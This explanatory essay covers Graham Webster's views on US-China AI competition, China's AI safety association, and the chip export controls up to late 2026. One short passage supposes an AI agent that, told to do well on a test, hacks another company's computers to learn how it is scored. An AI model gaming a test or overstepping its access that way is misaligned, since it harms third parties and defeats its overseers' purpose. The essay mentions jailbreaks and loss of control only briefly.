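In November 2023, Britain and the United States founded the first AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. China attended the summit where they were announced and signed its declaration, but a year later it was not among the ten founding members of an international network of such institutes. In February 2025, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, by Caroline Meinhardt and Webster, examined what looked like a Chinese counterpart.

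Meinhardt and Webster found that the China AI Safety and Development Association was a consortium of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and a government think tank. It described itself as representing China in dialogue with foreign institutes. Its website was only in English, had many broken links, and named ten experts but no director. Meinhardt and Webster could not tell whether the association was formally a government office. They thought it showed that China still wanted to take part in international talks on AI safety, but they could not say why China had been absent before. Its bureaucracy may have been slow, or the organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners.

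The name is also hard to translate because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Chinese leaders often speak of balancing *anquan* with development, so it isn't surprising that the association covers both. The think tank in the consortium published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before today's AI safety community took shape. A foreign scientist who reads "safety" may expect research on keeping powerful models under control, while a Chinese official may also be thinking of network security.

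Later assessments were mixed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that the association had leading experts but faced obstacles to gaining influence.

Xi Jinping mentioned AI "loss of control" in a speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, wrote in the DigiChina forum that this was Xi's first known reference to such a risk specifically from AI. She was not sure that Xi meant what AI safety researchers mean by the phrase, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or a preference for domestic technology. Webster did not contribute to that forum.

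### Webster on AI risks and open models

Webster told Hendrix that he divides talk of catastrophic AI risk into two parts. One is the fear that a superintelligence will escape and kill everyone. He called this "fun sci-fi stuff" that nobody needs to take very seriously, partly because such events are hard to predict. That is a weak reason, since an event can be hard to predict and still be likely enough to worry about. Earlier in the interview he was less dismissive, calling himself "quite agnostic" about existential risk.

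The other part is the use of AI to make existing dangers worse. A moderately skilled attacker might use AI to design a harmful DNA sequence and then have it made, or to automate hacking. Webster had a hunch that both countries were paying reasonable attention to these dangers, and he saw a common interest in keeping such capabilities from spreading. *Beyond DeepSeek* gives some reason to doubt that Chinese companies were doing enough. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a US government test in which DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more susceptible than comparable American ones to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). They recommend that American researchers work with Chinese labs on such problems.

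Some dangers would not fit neatly into either part. Suppose an AI agent, told to do well on a test, broke into another company's computers to learn how the test was scored. That would be a cyberattack no person had ordered, but far from a plan to take over the world.

Such dangers raise the question of "at what point should systems stop being open source", which Webster thought neither action plan had answered. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot take back the copies that people have downloaded. Webster didn't propose a threshold. He said both governments seemed more interested in getting their companies' open models into use and earning money from the services around them.

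Xi renewed China's commitment to open source in his July 2026 speech, but Schaefer told DigiChina readers to expect more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. She also thought Chinese companies had a commercial reason to close their models, since training the largest ones costs so much that the companies will need the revenue. The Jamestown Foundation says Beijing may settle on "tiered governance" of open-weight models to balance their risks.

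## Webster on chip export controls and the AI race

Washington can't stop a Chinese company from publishing an open-weight model, but it can try to limit the compute, or processing power, available to train and run the next one. Its export controls require a license to sell advanced AI chips, and the tools for making them, to buyers in China. Webster has focused on the reasons people give for competing with China at all. He told Hendrix that Americans rarely specify "what are we competing over", and he didn't say in that interview whether Washington should tighten the controls or drop them.

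### How the controls changed

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration stopped Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, from selling their best chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the policy a landmark in relations between the two countries. Officials said they wanted to restrain China's military modernization, but they also had a broader reason. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told The Wire China that the most advanced AI would bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages" that America should never surrender to a rival.

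Officials tightened the rules over the next two years. In October 2023 they revised them to address several loopholes, according to CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*. In December 2024 they extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it working, and to more of the equipment for making that memory. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* also lists much wider use of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which Washington claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

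President Trump has both tightened and loosened the controls. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers. The administration blocked it in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and approved the much better H200 in December. David Feith complained in a text published by the Hudson Institute that the policy had become less clear. The H200 has over six times the H20's processing power and nine times the maximum the controls permit, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. It is less advanced than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) still rates it as well suited to training and running large models.

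In July 2026 a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was also restricting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reported that Beijing let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case that August, but most of the chips Washington had licensed for the two companies had to stay outside the mainland. In November Nvidia announced that it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter but had stopped shipping them. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne 2026) reported that the announcement raised doubts about the licensing deal between the two governments. Nvidia also left Chinese data center revenue out of its next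 forecast (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

Washington tightened the controls again that month. Chinese developers had been renting American chips in data centers outside China, and a rule in force since November 19, 2026 restricts this by requiring a license for chips going to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so about 750 would reach the limit. Sellers also need licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk"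 that buyers would divert chips elsewhere, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

### What the race is about

Hendrix asked Webster about a congressional hearing in April 2025 at which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that every American would soon have the equivalent of an Einstein on their phone. Schmidt then asked what would happen if that Einstein were Chinese. Webster doubted the prediction and thought there was something xenophobic in the question, but he tried to answer it by asking what people would use the AI for. He said Chinese censorship would matter to someone researching human rights abuses in China, but for someone doing math or writing code, "it doesn't matter if it's Chinese."

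That answer doesn't consider code carefully enough. A company that uses a model to write its software has good reason to care whether the model's developers could have trained it to leave security holes, and which government could force them to. But his method is sound because it replaces a general fear of Chinese AI with specific risks that people can check.

Unlike people who dismiss talk of competition altogether, Webster takes the military risk seriously. He told Hendrix that the American and Chinese militaries are building forces that might fight each other, and that both would make good use of very powerful AI. He called it "totally reasonable" for someone at the Pentagon who worries about a war to want any breakthrough to happen in the United States.

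Military uses could justify some controls even if superintelligence never arrives, but they don't explain very well why the controls are so broad. The same chip can help choose targets or run a shopping app, and an army may need only a small part of a country's supply, so halving the total might not leave the army short. Limiting a whole country's compute makes more sense if the purpose is to stop that country from being first to reach an inflection point, the supposed moment when AI becomes so capable that whoever has it gains a decisive advantage.

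Webster is agnostic about whether such a moment is coming and calls it "a big bet". He also doubts two assumptions that people tend to make with it, and calls both "insane". One is that the machine would stay under its developers' control, which many people who work on AI safety don't expect. The other is that AI advances along a single path on which one country is simply ahead.

The vocabulary makes the bet harder to examine. The Commerce Department announced its November 2026 rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips". These are data center chips that already run ordinary chatbots. An official who calls them superintelligence chips assumes the inflection point without arguing for it.

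But a bet can still be worth making. Governments often insure against unlikely disasters, and someone who gives the inflection point a one in ten chance might still want controls if they worked and had few downsides. Webster acknowledged that policymakers "have to make bets". His argument is stronger as a demand that they state the odds and the downsides than as a reason to reject the controls.

### "Democratic AI"

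Webster told Hendrix that it was "completely nuts" to think a system would be democratic because OpenAI or Anthropic had built it. Some supporters of the race say the world needs democratic AI, by which they mean AI from American companies. Webster had already written in his newsletter, in a line he later quoted on Bluesky, that nobody can assume systems from the United States, or controlled by Americans, are democratic in any meaningful sense.

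The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for AI that is objective and free of ideology, but treats references to diversity programs as unacceptable. To Webster, this sounded like the vague clauses he had spent years translating from Chinese, which forbid information services from harming the public good and in practice let officials decide what is illegal. He called the American version political censorship too, though he expected the courts to have a say.

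Someone could accept everything Webster says here and still prefer that the most powerful AI systems be built in the United States, because American courts, elections and newspapers can restrain American companies in ways that have no close Chinese equivalent. But to defend that preference, they would need to show which institutions would control the systems and that those institutions still work.

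### Open technology and security reviews

Webster was writing about technology and rivalry before the chip controls existed. *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism*, a 2021 Foreign Affairs essay by Webster and Sherman, begins with a summit of the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States). The statements after the summit did not mention China, although its growing strength was the obvious reason for the group. In the essay's subtitle, Webster and Sherman urge democracies not to let the dream of the open internet die. This shows that Webster was thinking about what democracies might lose by organizing technology around a rival, but it doesn't commit him to opposing export controls, since a country can keep its internet open without selling everyone its best chips.

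China also restricts American technology. In the spring of 2023, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the American memory chip maker Micron. Writing for DigiChina that April, Webster asked whether such reviews would remain granular or become a way to ban entire companies. The CAC's decision in May fell between the two. It told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products but did not restrict other customers.

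Webster's question now applies to Washington too. The 2022 controls mainly restricted chips based on their performance and destination. Under the November 2026 rule, a data center in a third country may need a license for its chips because of where its customers are headquartered, regardless of how they plan to use the compute.

### The case for tighter controls

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire gives the most useful numbers on the other side. He estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's production can grow while these percentages fall, because Nvidia's is growing faster.

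These figures weaken one of the main objections to controls, that they push China to replace American chips with its own. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that controls have sped up Chinese investment and workarounds while costing American companies revenue they could have spent on research. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the Biden controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Both may be right about China's effort, but if McGuire is right about the results, China will still be very short of compute for several years, and every H200 that Washington allows in will provide compute that Huawei can't.

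McGuire's later figures are forecasts that depend on how quickly Chinese factories improve. By August 2026, James was reporting that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market. That doesn't contradict McGuire, because a company can dominate a market its main rival has almost left while still producing little by world standards.

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for selling to China to keep it dependent on American technology. Beijing's behavior in 2026 counts against this argument. It is trying to avoid dependence by admitting foreign chips case by case, even though Chinese companies want many more. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* points out that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance, so it is hard to say how much of the effort Washington caused.

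In an essay on who will lead in AI by 2028, Anthropic argues for tighter controls. In the scenario it warns about, Washington leaves loopholes open and Chinese companies use American compute to catch up or even pull ahead. Authoritarian governments then shape the rules for AI and can use the best models to automate repression. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from the policy it recommends, just as Nvidia would gain from the opposite one. Webster's remarks on democratic AI cast doubt on Anthropic's confidence that leadership by companies in democratic nations would be safe, though they don't address the fear of repression.

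Some supporters of export controls also use Webster's point about losing control of AI to argue for them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, sets out the reasoning. If AI that builds its own successors would be dangerous, American companies should approach it slowly, but they can do that only if China is slower too. Export controls would then give the companies more time to work on safety. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks doubts about controlling AI weaken the case for restrictions, but it works only if the companies use the time for safety. A company that believes it's in a race will be tempted to use a longer lead to go faster.

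### What being denied the best chips does to China

Webster suggested to Hendrix that the ban on top chips might even help China. American companies were all trying to build the world's largest and most expensive computing centers at once. Chinese companies couldn't compete at that scale, so they invested in other things. If scale doesn't bring "the ultimate victory", he said, those investments may prove more productive on average.

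The ban could help China only if American companies are overspending because each fears falling behind the others. Chinese companies could choose to spend less without a ban, but the ban would keep them out of that contest and give them a reason to make their models cheaper to train and run. But chips are also needed to run models for customers, so the shortage would hurt China even if it ignored superintelligence and focused only on AI for factories and hospitals.

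### Superintelligence near or far

The case for export controls is strongest if superintelligence is two or three years away and requires large amounts of compute. Chips that China couldn't buy in 2027 would have mattered during the decisive period, and most of the factories it builds in response would open too late. Lost sales would hardly matter, and it would be urgent to close China's remaining routes to compute, such as smuggling and rented data centers. This scenario is also the most dangerous, because China might take desperate measures if it expected to lose, and the two governments would have little time to agree on how to keep a superintelligent system under control.

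If superintelligence is decades away, or there is never a single threshold, Chinese chipmakers have time to catch up while export controls keep American ones out of a large market. A lead of some months in the best model would matter less than how widely each country uses AI, which Webster thinks most Chinese officials focus on. The case for selling chips to China is then stronger, but the case for restricting chipmaking tools may not weaken at all, since those tools help determine whether China can supply itself with chips in the 2030s.

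Rhodium Group's estimates show how much depends on timing. They compare all the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms, at home or rented abroad, under a looser and a stricter US policy. Under the looser policy, Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American compute through the big American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, Washington ends H200 licenses and enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access.

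| US compute as a multiple of China's | Looser policy | Stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times |
| 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

The choice of policy makes a big difference in 2027. By 2030, it matters enormously if Chinese chipmaking disappoints, but much less if it succeeds. Someone who expects an inflection point in 2027 can therefore support strict controls without worrying much about Huawei, while someone who expects nothing decisive before 2035 first needs to judge how well Chinese chip factories will do. Rhodium Group thinks the White House will probably keep wavering between the two policies rather than fully adopt either.

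### What the gap between models can show

Chinese models are close behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Both estimates exclude models that companies withhold from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April, so the gap between the two countries' strongest systems may be larger.

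The controls should be judged against a world in which China could have bought every chip it wanted, though nobody can observe that world. Tarun Chhabra, who leads national security policy at Anthropic, makes this comparison in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He says China has the engineers, the electricity and the money, and that the race would be much tighter without controls. A three-month gap might have been no gap at all, or a Chinese lead.

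A larger gap wouldn't prove that the controls had worked, either. American companies might be ahead because they have more money or started earlier.

The controls have also never been tested without stockpiling or suspected violations. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stockpiled chip parts before restrictions took effect, and that the supercomputer on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model probably broke the rules. The Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, until November 2026, and Rhodium Group writes that officials had stalled the decision for months. A small gap could therefore mean that compute matters less than Washington thought, which would support Webster's suggestion about scale, or that Chinese companies obtained more compute than the rules allowed.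 Evidence from inside the Chinese labs would help distinguish these explanations, such as how many chips each lab had for a given model and which experiments it gave up for lack of them.
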